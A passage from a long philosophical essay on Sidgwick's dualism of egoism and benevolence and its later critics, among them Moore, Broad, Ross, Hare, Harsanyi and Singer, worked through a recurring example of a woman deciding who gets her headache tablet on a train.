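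But utilitarian duty can require a man to risk his life. His life might be worthless to him without the happiness of one or two people, but he may have to die for strangers. Strong sympathy can even work against duty, since hardly anyone feels for mankind as he feels for his wife, his children or his close friends. Duty may require him to sacrifice their happiness as well as his own. Sidgwick also mentions people who try to relieve misery that they can do little to lessen, and who suffer from sharing it. Others do most good by working nearly alone for results they never expect to see.

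It would also not be enough for everyone to become so sympathetic that they always behaved well. Sympathy can move a person to help far more strongly than the pleasure of helping would justify, so the woman might gladly hand over the tablet and be worse off for it. Sidgwick pointed out that even if people never felt tempted to put themselves first, their conduct would not necessarily be reasonable by the egoist's standard.

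### A God who makes duty pay

If a rational egoist believed that an omnipotent God wanted universal happiness, rewarded those who promoted it and punished those who did not, he would certainly have an adequate sanction for living as a utilitarian. Sidgwick noted that the rewards need not come from a person, since enlightened Buddhists attribute them to an impersonal law. But an egoist who acted on either belief would still be promoting other people's happiness for the sake of his own, so he would not have accepted benevolence as an ultimate principle.

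Sidgwick then asked whether ethics by itself gives any ground for such a belief. He thought he saw, as clearly as any axiom in arithmetic or geometry, that he should treat others as he thought they should treat him and do what was best for universal happiness. He found no similar intuition that anyone would reward him for doing so. He did want duty to be rewarded, but a large proportion of human desires go unfulfilled. He also rejected the Kantian idea that he might regard his duties as God's commands for practical purposes without claiming to know that God exists. He could not even imagine that state of mind, except as a "momentary half-wilful irrationality".

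Sidgwick did not reject the assumption outright. In the last paragraph of the seventh edition, he asks whether we may believe that duty and interest coincide because our beliefs about conduct would otherwise contradict each other. If natural science consists only of what follows from self-evident premises, he thought, ethics should meet the same standard. But we may accept some general propositions about nature only because we are strongly disposed to believe them and our other beliefs would not cohere without them. In that case, he thought, it is harder to reject a similar assumption in ethics. He left the matter to general philosophy. The comparison seems to me weaker than he allowed, since we could also restore coherence by giving up egoism or benevolence, and neither requires any belief about how the universe is governed.

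### How the ending changed

The first edition ended much more bleakly. Sidgwick wrote there that unless we believe in a perfect moral order, "the Cosmos of Duty is thus really reduced to a Chaos", and the attempt to frame a perfect ideal of rational conduct was bound to fail. Critics objected strongly, and he dropped most of the final paragraph in the second edition of 1877. He changed the chapter again in 1890 in response to a German critic, Professor von Gizycki.

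In the seventh edition, Sidgwick says that without the belief we would have to give up making morality completely rational, but not morality itself. We would still have reason to do our duty in the ordinary cases where it agrees with our interest, and sympathy and upbringing would support it. Where duty and interest conflict, practical reason "would cease to be a motive on either side", and the stronger set of non-rational impulses would decide. The woman on the train faces such a conflict, so whether she keeps the tablet would depend on whether her wish to be rid of the headache is stronger than her pity.

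In the revised ending, Sidgwick is calmer about the consequences, but his diagnosis has hardly changed. He still writes of "an ultimate and fundamental contradiction" in our apparent intuitions, and says it would seem to follow that they are illusory. If they are, it is not obvious why we should trust them even where they agree. Andre (1979), in *Sidgwick and Ethical Intuitionism*, thinks Sidgwick could perhaps still claim to know what is right in those cases, but also finds it plausible that Sidgwick's scepticism is complete. In the symposium, Phillips suggests that the contradiction might have committed Sidgwick to an error theory, the view that moral judgements are meant to state truths but there are no moral truths. Crisp suspects that Sidgwick would have found this too quick and too pessimistic.

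### What kind of conflict it is

If we take "contradiction" at face value, both principles are about what I have most reason to do, all things considered. Egoism then implies that I have more reason to choose A than B, and benevolence implies the reverse, so at least one of them is false. Andre concludes that they cannot both be self-evident. Benevolence may still be mandatory for everyone, because the false principle may be egoism. But Sidgwick's tests do not show which to reject, since the test of consistency reveals only that something is wrong, and both principles seemed equally reasonable to him on reflection. To save benevolence, one would need a separate reason to doubt egoism, such as the evolutionary explanation that some philosophers offered a century later.

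Other passages suggest that both principles could be true. In the lecture note, Sidgwick calls it reasonable "from the point of view of the universe" to prefer the greater good, and reasonable for the individual to prefer his own. These claims need not contradict each other, just as two people facing opposite ways can both be right when one says the shop is on the left and the other says it is on the right. But a person still cannot act on both when they conflict. Whether benevolence is mandatory then depends on whether it binds someone who declines to take the universal point of view. Shaver thinks the egoist can decline. Phillips answers that this overlooks the authority of genuine reasons, which bind people whether or not they are interested in them. If egoism and benevolence both have that authority, the woman must act against one requirement of reason whatever she does with the tablet.

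Phillips thinks that Sidgwick's arguments, unlike some of his explicit statements, support only a milder conflict. On this view, a person has agent-relative reasons to promote her own good and agent-neutral reasons to promote everyone's, and when neither defeats the other she may reasonably act on either. The woman would then have a reason to hand over the tablet, but she could keep it without being irrational. Phillips finds a hint of this view in the first edition, where Sidgwick uses "reasonable", which in ordinary speech suggests permission. Crisp objects that in such contexts Sidgwick uses "reasonable" as a technical term for what one has the strongest ultimate reason to do. The permissive reading does seem strained, since Sidgwick would hardly have called it a contradiction for reason to permit two different acts.

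A permission to favour oneself is more plausible as a view in its own right, and it need not be unlimited. How far I may favour myself could depend on how much is at stake for each person. Suppose the tablet is worth 1 to the woman and 8 to the stranger, and she may count her own good three times over. Keeping it then scores 3 and giving it away scores 8, so she ought to give it away, even though nothing requires her to weigh his good equally with hers. To justify keeping it, she would have to count her own good more than eight times over. Crisp finds a view of this sort much more plausible than Sidgwick's dualism, and finds its absence from the *Methods* a little mysterious. He guesses that Sidgwick would have dismissed it for relying on judgement in each particular case. But one could fix the weights in advance, and the result might be no less precise than the comparisons of pleasure that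 both egoism and utilitarianism already require.

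## 1903 onwards: Moore, Broad and Ross on whether the benevolence axiom is true as stated

Sidgwick's dualism requires two coherent principles, so it would disappear if egoism made no sense. G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher of the next generation, argued in Chapter III of *Principia Ethica* (1903) that egoism contradicts itself. If he was right, the woman on the train cannot defend keeping the tablet by calling her relief "my own good".

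### Moore and Broad on "my own good"

Moore asked what that phrase could mean. A tablet can belong to me, and so can the relief I get from it, but he thought the goodness of my relief could not. If it is good that I have the relief, it is good absolutely, not just good for me. In that case everyone else has as much reason as I do to aim at my having it.

The egoist claims that each person's own happiness ought to be his sole ultimate end. Moore thought this could only mean that each person's happiness is the sole good, the one thing anybody ought to aim at. Call the woman on the train Anna and the stranger Ben. On Moore's translation, egoism implies both of these statements:

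- Anna's happiness is the only good thing there is.
- Ben's happiness is the only good thing there is.

They cannot both be true. An egoist might claim only that it is fitting for Anna to pursue her own happiness, but Moore replied that "fitting" here can only mean good absolutely, which brings the contradiction back. He thought the phrase "my own good" obscured the problem, and that Mill relied on the same confusion when he moved from the claim that each person desires his own happiness to the claim that the general happiness is desirable.

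C. D. Broad, another Cambridge philosopher, defended the egoist's consistency. An egoist can reply to Moore that she never said anything about the only good thing there is. What she believes about Anna and Ben is this:

- Anna ought to aim at Anna's happiness.
- Ben ought to aim at Ben's happiness.

Both statements can be true even though Anna and Ben have only one tablet and their aims conflict, just as each of two chess players ought to try to win. Shaver reports that Broad thought the egoist could concede even more. She can grant that five units of pleasure for someone else are a greater good than four for herself, as long as she denies that anyone has a duty to produce more good rather than less. So Anna can admit that Ben's relief, worth 8, is a greater good than her own, worth 1, and keep the tablet without contradicting herself.

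Broad's position seems stronger than Moore's. Moore gets his contradiction only by replacing the egoist's "ought" with his own "good absolutely". He did so because, as Hurka points out, he held in *Principia Ethica* that "right" simply means "cause of a good result". On that definition, anyone who denies that we ought to produce the best results is misusing a word. But Anna does not seem to be asking about the meaning of a word when she asks whether she ought to produce the best result even if it would leave her worse off.

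In his later book *Ethics*, Moore gave up the definition and called it self-evident that it is always wrong to knowingly make the world worse than one could have made it. Hurka remarks that this offers little argument to anyone who doubts it. The change also weakens the case against the egoist, who may be mistaken in denying a self-evident principle but does not contradict herself.

Trying to make Sidgwick's axiom true by definition raises a similar problem. Sidgwick's second premise is that a rational being is bound to aim at good generally. Shaver says in *Utilitarianism and Egoism in Sidgwickian Ethics* that Phillips thinks this premise is analytic, or true because of what its words mean. If it is, Anna can accept it as a definition of "good" and deny that anything is good in that sense.

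### Ross and duties that hold other things equal

Most people who reject Sidgwick's benevolence axiom are not egoists. They care how much good an act does, but they think it also matters whether the act breaks a promise or harms somebody. W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher, gave this view its best-known form in *The Right and the Good* (1930).

Ross held that we have several "prima facie duties", each of which settles what we should do only if no weightier duty opposes it. By this term Ross meant real considerations, much like what philosophers now call pro tanto reasons, although the Latin suggests things that merely look like duties at first sight. Shaver counts seven on Ross's list and says that Ross presented four of them as instances of the duty to promote good. The other three are gratitude, making amends, and keeping promises.

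In one of Ross's examples, you have promised to meet a friend, and on the way you come across people seriously injured in an accident. You ought to stop and help. But the promise still matters, because you should feel some compunction about breaking it and may owe your friend something to make up for it. Ross took this to show that a stronger duty can outweigh a promise without cancelling it.

This answers one of Sidgwick's main complaints about common-sense morality, that its rules contradict each other and therefore need exceptions. You can consistently hold that you ought, other things equal, to meet your friend and that you ought, other things equal, to help the victims. The two duties would contradict each other only if each were taken to determine what you ought to do, all things considered. Broad complained that Sidgwick had attributed an extreme view to common sense, and Sidgwick's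 own examples do include the maxim that justice should be done "though the sky should fall".

Ross offered no formula for weighing duties against each other. He thought there was always a fact about which duty was weightier but that we often cannot know it, so he called a right act a "fortunate act".

He still thought we have a prima facie duty to produce as much good as we can, and that it was "plainly false" to say we have none. Broad also accepted such a duty, and thought any view had to include it.

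### A promise and two readings of the axiom

Sidgwick wrote that each of us is "morally bound" to regard another's good as much as our own, but not whether other duties can outweigh this one. There are two ways to read him:

- (Strong reading) Each person ought, all things considered, to do whatever produces the most good, counting everyone's good equally.
- (Weak reading) Each person has a duty to produce the most good, counting everyone's good equally, but other duties can outweigh it.

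Suppose Anna has no headache this time, so her own comfort is not at stake. This morning she promised her tablet to a friend, Clare, who will board at the next station with a migraine. The tablet would do 7 units of good for Clare and 8 for Ben. These figures include all the effects of breaking the promise, such as Clare's disappointment and any loss of trust. Anna phones to ask whether she may give Ben the tablet instead, but Clare holds her to the promise.

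On the strong reading, Anna must give the tablet to Ben, because 8 is more than 7. On the weak reading, the extra unit is a reason to give it to Ben, but her promise may be a stronger reason to keep it for Clare. In *Rossian pluralism egoism and pleasure*, Crisp (2016) quotes Ross as saying that promise-keeping should normally come before benevolence. Crisp adds that Ross's example shows how inclined many people are to think that breaking a promise matters in itself, whatever the effects on utility.

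Now suppose that Clare has only a mild headache, and the tablet would do her 1 unit of good. Ross could agree with Sidgwick that Ben should have it, but they would still disagree about what Anna owes Clare afterwards. For Ross, Anna may have to make it up to Clare. On the strong reading, she has to only if that would do more good than anything else she could do.

### Hurka's charge of equivocation

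Hurka argues that Sidgwick needed both readings and never chose between them. To get utilitarianism, Sidgwick needed the strong reading, since the weak one leaves open what Anna should do with the tablet. But he needed the weak reading to claim that other moralists agreed with him, since Kant, for example, did not think that benevolence permits us to lie or kill whenever this would do more good.

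Read as strong, the axiom is hard to accept as self-evident, because it permits killing one innocent person to bring about slightly greater benefits for others. The British philosopher Derek Parfit, who admired the *Methods* more than any other book on ethics, thought it "simply false" that Sidgwick's "plain man" would refuse to put his own happiness before someone else's greater happiness. It is even less credible that the plain man would agree to the killing.

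Hurka considers this more than a slip because Sidgwick had faulted common-sense rules for the same thing. He thinks that people accept benevolence, like the rule about promises, only in a form that leaves hard cases open. He finds the same ambiguity in prudence. To be part of utilitarianism, it has to give way when I could do more good for others, but to support egoism, it must require me to pursue my own good even then.

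Hurka traces both problems to Sidgwick's failure to grasp clearly the idea that Ross later called prima facie duty. Without it, Sidgwick tended to assume that if consequences matter at all in common-sense morality, nothing else does. He described the duty to compensate people we have harmed as a simple deduction from benevolence, because compensation restores the happiness we have destroyed. But I could restore the same total by giving an equal benefit to a stranger, and hardly anyone would think that this fulfilled my duty to the person I harmed. Likewise, Hurka says, common-sense morality permits lying to an invalid only when the benefit is large, which suggests that the duty not to lie has some weight of its own.

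One of Sidgwick's objections still stands. Even when no other duty conflicts with a promise, it can be unclear whether the promise binds, since I may have made it under coercion or because someone hid an important fact from me. Ross replied that both parties tacitly attach conditions to a promise, but people can disagree about what those conditions are. Hurka concedes that this is a serious problem, because if it is self-evident that we ought to keep promises, we should be able to tell by reflection which ones to keep. He replies that benevolence has similar problems, such as the choice between total and average good. It is also not obvious that a pleasure twice as intense is always twice as good, which Sidgwick believed and Moore doubted.

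### Shaver's defence of the weak reading

Shaver agrees that the strong reading fails Sidgwick's test of agreement, and concludes that Sidgwick must have intended the weak one. He thinks the egoist can agree too, since the axiom applies only from the point of view of the universe. Against common-sense morality, the argument goes like this:

1. Producing good, with equal concern for everyone, is one of our duties.
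2. People who believe in common-sense morality already accept this duty alongside others.
3. None of the other supposed duties passes Sidgwick's tests.
4. So nothing remains to outweigh the duty to produce good, and it always decides what we should do.

The text supports the first step well. In Book IV, Sidgwick says his argument shows that the utilitarian principle is one moral axiom but "does not prove that it is sole or supreme". He also wrote in his lectures that common sense treats the promotion of good as one rule among others, while utilitarianism makes it the supreme rule.

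Shaver tests the second step with an example from T. M. Scanlon. A man trapped in a television transmission unit during a World Cup match is suffering painful shocks. We can free him only by stopping the broadcast for fifteen minutes, which would spoil the game for millions of viewers. Even if their combined loss is greater than his pain, it is clearly wrong to leave him there until the match ends. Shaver accepts this, but thinks we still have some reason to avoid the viewers' loss. If so, the example refutes the strong reading but not the weak one.

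The defence then depends mainly on the third step. If promises have no weight of their own, Anna should give Ben the tablet because of the one extra unit of good, as on the strong reading. But Sidgwick can no longer claim that this is self-evident. Hurka raises this objection to any such defence, since the conclusion now depends on an argument that runs through eleven chapters of the *Methods*.

He also thinks the defence cannot explain the dualism. A duty to promote my own good and a duty to promote everyone's do not contradict each other if other duties can outweigh both. To restore the contradiction, Sidgwick would have to show that each was the only self-evident duty, which is impossible. Shaver answers that the conflict Sidgwick had in mind is between egoism and utilitarianism, both of which go beyond the axioms. This conflict arises because some people take the point of view of the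 universe and others do not, and either choice is reasonable. Shaver's answer saves the dualism but makes benevolence optional for the egoist.

Shaver admits that Sidgwick was sometimes unfair in arguing for the third step. Sidgwick cannot reject the duty to keep promises on the ground that it does not settle conflicts between duties, since weak benevolence does not settle them either. Some apparent confusions within a duty also disappear if we divide it into two duties. For example, Sidgwick asked whether truthfulness requires us only to say what is true, or also to avoid leading people to false conclusions. A defender of common sense can answer that these are separate duties and we have both.

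Sidgwick argues more successfully against the idea that we should reward people according to desert. If we reward results, we reward talent and good luck. If we reward effort, a determinist will say that effort also comes from causes outside the person's control. Shaver thinks this difficulty lies within the duty itself, so it remains even if other duties can outweigh that duty.

Promises fall somewhere in between. Suppose I promise you some food and then discover that it is poisoned, but you do not believe me and refuse to release me from the promise. Ross thought that a promise still binds even if keeping it would harm the other person, though another duty may outweigh it. Many people would say I have no reason at all to hand over the food. Ross was less sure about a promise of £100 to a pauper who becomes rich before the money is due. He thought one could reasonably say either that it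 binds or that it has lapsed.

Sidgwick held that some promises bind and others do not because keeping the first kind generally does good. Shaver thinks it is harder to find an explanation that does not refer to consequences, though he allows that there may be one. This counts in Sidgwick's favour, but the fourth step of the argument requires every rival duty to fail, and Shaver's point does not show that Anna's promise to Clare has no weight. Nobody forced or tricked Anna into making it, and Clare has refused to release her.

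### Paytas's reply to both charges

Tyler Paytas (2025), in *Sidgwick's Critique of Deontology*, defends Sidgwick against the charges of equivocation and unfairness. He proposes a third reading of benevolence, on which anyone who is promoting good ought to aim at everyone's good, not just his own. This reading allows other duties to limit what we may do to promote good. So Anna may still keep the tablet for Clare because she promised, but she may not prefer Clare to Ben merely because Clare is her friend.

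This reading explains better than the strong one how Sidgwick could claim Kant's support, since a person can think both that lying is wrong and that he should care impartially about human happiness. It also fits Sidgwick's remark that utilitarianism requires benevolence as a rational basis, which need not mean that benevolence is sufficient. But it is harder to accept than the weak reading. Ross could allow that friendship gives Anna a further reason to help Clare, while Paytas's version excludes any basic reason to give a friend's good more weight. Many people believe in such reasons, but Paytas answers that Sidgwick had grounds to suspect their judgement, because family affection and the practical advantages of looking after those nearby may have distorted it.

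On unfairness, Paytas points out that Sidgwick asked only that principles "approximately realize" his four conditions, so benevolence can meet them better than promise-keeping does without meeting them perfectly. He also thinks Ross only moves the problem of conflicting duties. Anna no longer has contradictory beliefs, but she still has to decide who gets the tablet, and Ross gives her no principle for deciding.

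Hurka had objected that Sidgwick was in the same position, because he could not compare pleasures exactly. Paytas replies that the two kinds of uncertainty are different. Anna lacks a fact about Ben and Clare if she does not know whose migraine is worse, but she lacks knowledge of ethics if she knows both figures and still cannot tell whether her promise outweighs one extra unit of relief. Paytas argues that if we can intuit moral principles, we should usually also be able to intuit how they fit together. His argument gives some reason, though not a strong one, to prefer a theory with fewer basic duties. As Hurka says in defending Ross, we do not know every mathematical truth, and there is no obvious reason to expect fuller knowledge of morality.

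Paytas also tries to solve a puzzle about the end of the *Methods*. Moore and Broad could not see why a God who rewarded virtue would resolve the dualism, since egoism and utilitarianism would still give different explanations of why an act was right. Paytas thinks Sidgwick was drawn to a narrower principle than egoism, namely that it is irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness. Someone who accepts this principle can still care about other people for their own sake. If God made up every loss, Anna could follow both it and benevolence. Without such a God, the principle would forbid her to give up 1 unit of relief even to spare Ben 8, so benevolence could guide her only when following it did not reduce her own happiness overall.

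### What the weak reading requires

Few of these philosophers reject the weak reading. Ross and Broad accepted it, and Shaver attributes it to Sidgwick. Hurka thinks it is plausible enough to win general agreement but still faces objections. An egoist who denies that other people's good gives her any reason can accept the weak reading only if the axiom applies just to those who take the point of view of the universe, as Shaver proposes.

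If the weak axiom applies to everyone, Anna cannot treat Ben's migraine as irrelevant, and she needs some other consideration to justify choosing the smaller good. In the original case on the train, she has made no promise, owes nobody any gratitude and has nothing to make amends for. She can appeal only to the fact that the headache is hers. If that fact gives her no reason beyond the 1 unit of relief, the weak axiom requires her to hand over the tablet, because nothing outweighs the difference between 8 and 1. If it does give her a further reason, and that reason is strong enough, she could keep the tablet and still accept that she has a duty to promote Ben's good. The weak axiom sets no limit on how strong the reason can be.

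## 1950s–1981: Attempts to derive benevolence from consistency

The axiom of justice lets Anna keep the tablet, provided she would accept the same verdict if the roles were reversed. Between the 1950s and 1981, two philosophers and an economist tried to derive equal concern for everyone from this modest impartiality. If they succeeded, the case for benevolence would not depend on its being self-evident.

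### Hare's universal prescriptions

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare began with the meaning of "ought". He thought moral judgements were a kind of prescription, closer to "Shut the door" than to "The door is shut". If Anna sincerely agrees that she ought to give up the tablet, she is telling herself to do it, and she will do it if she can. (Sidgwick had claimed only that such a judgement brings some impulse to act.) Hare also held that moral judgements are universalizable. Whoever makes one must make the same judgement about any situation with the same general features, no matter who is in which position.

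Universalizability by itself requires little more than the axiom of justice does. But if a moral judgement is also a prescription, Anna must want Ben to keep the tablet in a case where she has the migraine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* recounts an example from Hare's *Freedom and Reason* (1963). A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors send their debtors to prison. If B says only "I will put A into prison", there may be nothing to say to him. If he says "I ought to put A into prison", he must also prescribe that C imprison him, which he is unlikely to do. Hare thought the argument worked even if B owed nobody anything, because B would still have to prescribe his own imprisonment in an imaginary case where he is in A's position. Hare admitted that a fanatic could escape the argument. Someone so devoted to the ideal of punishing debtors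 that he would go to prison for it can prescribe prison for every debtor, himself included.

Hare's later book *Moral Thinking* (1981) has a tighter version, meant to catch the fanatic too. Let 1 and 8 now stand for how strongly Anna and Ben want the tablet. The argument then goes like this:

1. If Anna asks what she ought to do, she must find a prescription that she can accept for this situation whichever of the two people she is.
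2. To suppose that she is Ben is to take on his preferences, at full strength, for that case.
3. So she has a preference of strength 1 for keeping the tablet, as Anna, and a preference of strength 8 for handing it over, as Ben.
4. One prescription has to cover both positions, so she weighs these preferences as she would weigh two conflicting wishes of her own, and 8 beats 1.

When more people are involved, she adds up the preferences on each side. This gives a form of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy preferences rather than produce happiness. The fanatic's ideal counts as one more preference, and he favours himself if he lets it override stronger or more widespread ones. The encyclopedia entry *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)* describes the ambition as showing that anyone who uses moral concepts consistently, in full awareness of the facts, must end up a utilitarian.

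Most of the argument depends on the second step, which is hard to accept. Napoleon badly wanted to win at Waterloo. I can know this, and imagine being him, without wanting him to win even in that imaginary case. Hare replied that the word "I" is partly prescriptive, so anyone who says "if I were Napoleon" already endorses Napoleon's wishes for that imaginary case. But Hare seems to be choosing a special use of "I" rather than discovering what the word means.

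The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also doubts that the logic of "ought" and "I" can settle which preferences count. People have preferences about their neighbours' sex lives and about their own funerals, and many preferences rest on mistaken beliefs. Hare was inclined to count all of them. A utilitarian who counts the neighbours' disapproval will often reach different verdicts from one who ignores it. Someone could use "ought" correctly without knowing which of the two is right.

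### The amoralist, and why Singer left Hare

Even if every step of the argument is sound, Anna can say "I'm keeping it" without using the word "ought". Hare accepted this. He thought that people, however rational and well informed, remain free to avoid the constraints of morality by declining to make moral judgements. Someone who does this, an amoralist, does not contradict herself, because she has made no universal prescription that her conduct could conflict with.

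Peter Singer studied with Hare at Oxford and relied on his theory for decades when arguing about practical questions. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Becoming a Moral Realist with Peter Singer* (2018), he says he was never completely comfortable with it, because an opponent could always reply, "I'm just not gonna use moral language", and talk about self-interest instead. Hare could not say that this opponent was irrational or had missed something. Singer wanted reason to require universalizing, but Hare thought the idea of an objective prescription was a kind of nonsense.

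Singer credits Thomas Nagel and above all Derek Parfit, whose *On What Matters* he read in draft, with persuading him that there may be objective moral truths, rather like those of mathematics. He then went back to Sidgwick's axioms and found them difficult to deny, though he says he is not certain of them. Singer (2025), in *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, connects the change with his work on *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), his book about Sidgwick with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. Around the same time he came to agree with Sidgwick that what matters is happiness, rather than preferences as he had previously thought.

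Singer can now call the amoralist mistaken, which Hare could not, but it is less clear that he has more to say to her. On his podcast Mindscape, Sean Carroll asked Singer how he would answer someone who thinks the right thing to do is whatever Sean Carroll wants. Singer replied that this person is ignoring, or giving no weight to, the fact that other people are like him. But Anna knows that Ben suffers as she does. She denies only that his suffering gives her a reason to hand over the tablet. Sidgwick reached the same point with the modest egoist and conceded that he had no proof.

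### Harsanyi's observer

The economist John Harsanyi approached the problem through the theory of choice under risk. According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), he claimed to have given the utilitarianism of Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick a modern foundation in preferences. In papers of 1953 and 1955, he argued that we should add different people's goods together. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Sidgwick and Hare both took this for granted.

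His two main arguments use a method of measuring utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had developed. The method gives a person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Suppose Anna's best outcome is no headache and her worst is a migraine. If she is indifferent between a mild headache for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of no headache and a 30 per cent chance of a migraine, the mild headache has a utility of 0.7. Her preferences must meet certain conditions. One is that if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z. Another is that mixing the same chance of some third outcome into two gambles does not reverse her preference between them. If she meets all the conditions, she will always prefer the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

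The impartial-observer argument has three premises:

1. One outcome is better than another if a rational and sympathetic observer would prefer it when he had an equal chance of being any of the people in it.
2. A rational observer maximises expected utility.
3. When a sympathetic observer imagines being a particular person, with that person's tastes, he prefers whatever is better for that person.

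On the train, the observer has a 50 per cent chance of being Anna and a 50 per cent chance of being Ben. Suppose that on his scale the tablet adds 1 unit of utility if he turns out to be Anna and 8 if he turns out to be Ben. He compares the expected gains:

Anna keeps it: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

Ben gets it: ½ × 0 + ½ × 8 = 4

So it is better for Ben to have it. In general, the observer ranks outcomes by average utility, which gives the same ranking as total utility when the number of people is fixed.

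The first premise already builds in impartiality with the words "equal chance". If the observer had a 90 per cent chance of being Anna, keeping the tablet would score 0.9 and giving it away 0.8. Anna knows who she is, so she can ask why she should choose as though she might be someone else. The adding comes from the second premise. Rawls also used an observer who does not know his place in society, but did not let him use probabilities and had him choose whatever was best for the worst off.

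### From gambles to a sum

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem does without the observer. Its premises concern what is better for each person and what is better overall:

1. What is better for each person, among risky prospects, fits expected utility theory.
2. What is better overall fits expected utility theory too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

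None of these mentions adding, but a coin toss shows where the adding comes from. Under one plan, Anna and Ben each get a tablet if the coin lands heads, and neither does if it lands tails. Under another plan, only Anna gets one on heads and only Ben on tails. If each person's good depends only on his or her own relief, both plans give each of them the same even chance, so by the third premise the plans are equally good overall. Let M be the overall value of an outcome. By the second premise,

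½ M(both) + ½ M(neither) = ½ M(Anna only) + ½ M(Ben only).

Setting M(neither) at 0 and doubling both sides gives

M(both) = M(Anna only) + M(Ben only).

When only Anna is affected, the overall ranking has to follow what is better for her, so the value of relieving her is her utility multiplied by some fixed weight. The same goes for Ben. The general result is

M = w₁ × (Anna's utility) + w₂ × (Ben's utility).

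An egalitarian may object to the third premise because the first plan never leaves one person in pain while the other is luckier. She may think this makes the plan better, even though it gives neither person a better chance.

The theorem requires both weights to be positive, but they need not be equal. If Anna's weight is 9 and Ben's is 1, keeping the tablet scores 9 and giving it away scores 8. To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add the premise that an outcome gets neither better nor worse if people merely swap their levels of well-being. They call this the Principle of Impartiality. It is very close to Sidgwick's first premise, that nobody's good matters more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe. Harsanyi supplied a reason, which Sidgwick lacked, to add up people's well-being once we are impartial.

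Harsanyi's two results also concern only which outcomes are better. An egoist of the kind Broad described can agree that it would be better if Ben had the tablet and still deny that she has any duty to bring about the better outcome.

### What the utilities measure

The economist Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, questioned whether Harsanyi's premises, even if true, lead to utilitarianism at all. A utilitarian adds up well-being, but Harsanyi's theorem adds up numbers that represent how good various gambles are for people, and those numbers need not measure well-being. Mongin and Pivato warn against confusing this technical objection with the familiar ethical complaints about utilitarianism.

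An example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk makes the difference plain. In one outcome, two people have 5 units of well-being each. In another, one has 10 and the other has none. The totals are equal, so a utilitarian is indifferent. But suppose that utility is the square root of well-being, which means that a certain 5 units is better for a person than an even chance of 10 or nothing. Then:

| Outcome | Total well-being | Total utility |
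|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 2.24 + 2.24 = 4.47 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 3.16 + 0 = 3.16 |

The equal outcome is now better. The unequal one would be as good as 5 units each only if the lucky person got 20. This view satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises, but it is prioritarianism, which holds that a gain matters more when the person who receives it is worse off.

Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, describes the objection as the claim that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is ordinal, while Harsanyi needed it to be cardinal. An ordinal scale only ranks things, while on a cardinal scale the sizes of the differences between them are also meaningful. Weymark concedes that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory, but he still faults the repair that other philosophers built on that feature.

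The most direct way to close the gap is to say that one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when it gives him more expected well-being. But then an even chance of doubling your well-being or losing all of it is just as good for you as keeping what you have, which is hard to believe. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, instead defends Harsanyi by denying that well-being has a precise quantity of its own. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow her comparison with boxes in a warehouse. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through the door, but "twice the size" could mean twice the side, twice the face area or twice the volume. If amounts of well-being are similarly unsettled, we may use the utilities to fix them. The worry is that utilitarianism would then be true partly because of how we chose to measure well-being.

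Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) try to avoid this by starting with an independent utilitarian ranking of risk-free outcomes. They assume that the ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that meets the theorem's conditions, and prove that anyone who obeys those conditions must use a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. A prioritarian would presumably question that assumption.

Even without such a repair, the theorem shows that attitudes to risk and to inequality are linked. If gambling with well-being is bad for people, then inequality of well-being counts against an outcome by the same amount. None of this supports giving the tablet to Anna, because Ben would gain more from it and is also worse off without it, so utilitarians and prioritarians both give it to him.

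### Singer's escalator

Hare and Harsanyi examined what follows from certain premises. In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer (1981) makes the bolder claim that creatures who reason with one another will tend over time to move towards equal concern for everyone. He compares beginning to reason to stepping onto an escalator whose top is out of sight. He thinks ethics developed in a similar way to mathematics. People learned to count because it was useful, with no idea that strictly logical steps would lead from counting to square roots and prime numbers.

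Like other social animals, our ancestors helped their relatives and those who had helped them. Once they could talk, they could ask each other for reasons. If a woman says that she may take the nuts other people have gathered but nobody may take hers, the others will ask what makes the two cases different. "Because I gain from one and lose from the other" will not satisfy them. She may say instead that great warriors deserve more nuts. Even if she says this only because she is a great warrior, she has now committed herself to giving up her extra share if someone else becomes the better fighter.

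In Singer's account, people next begin to question their customs, often after meeting foreigners. He retells Herodotus's story of the Persian king Darius, who asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers, and they refused at any price. Darius then asked some Indians, who did eat their dead parents, what they would accept to burn the bodies instead, and they begged him not to mention it. Someone who sees his own customs as one set among many may ask, as Socrates did, what justifies any of them.

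The last step is to see one's own interests in the same way, as one set among many, no more important than anyone else's similar interests. Singer's method of deciding is to imagine living the lives of everyone affected. If I must choose between dinner with three friends and a visit to my sick father, I compare his disappointment if I stay away with my friends' regret and my own loss of a pleasant evening if I go. Singer thought any rational being could in principle come to see that this is how to decide, and he expected the standards of social, rational beings "in some remote galaxy" to tend the same way.

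### Why the pressure could stop at justice

If Singer is right, reasoning counts against egoism in a way that it does not count against benevolence. His example of the nuts partly supports this, since nobody can expect a group to accept the principle that everyone ought to serve her interests. But "everyone ought to look after his or her own interests" favours no one in particular. Singer concedes that this universal egoism is disinterested and "not self-contradictory", and that someone could hold it and be unmoved by any objections. The comparison with mathematics therefore fails, because anyone who understands counting and denies that 7 is prime has made a mistake, while on Singer's own account the universal egoist has not contradicted herself.

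He therefore asks what could recommend universal egoism to a group, and considers these answers:

- It might be good for everyone, as some economists say of self-interest in a free market. In that case the basic principle is equal concern for all, and egoism is only a means.
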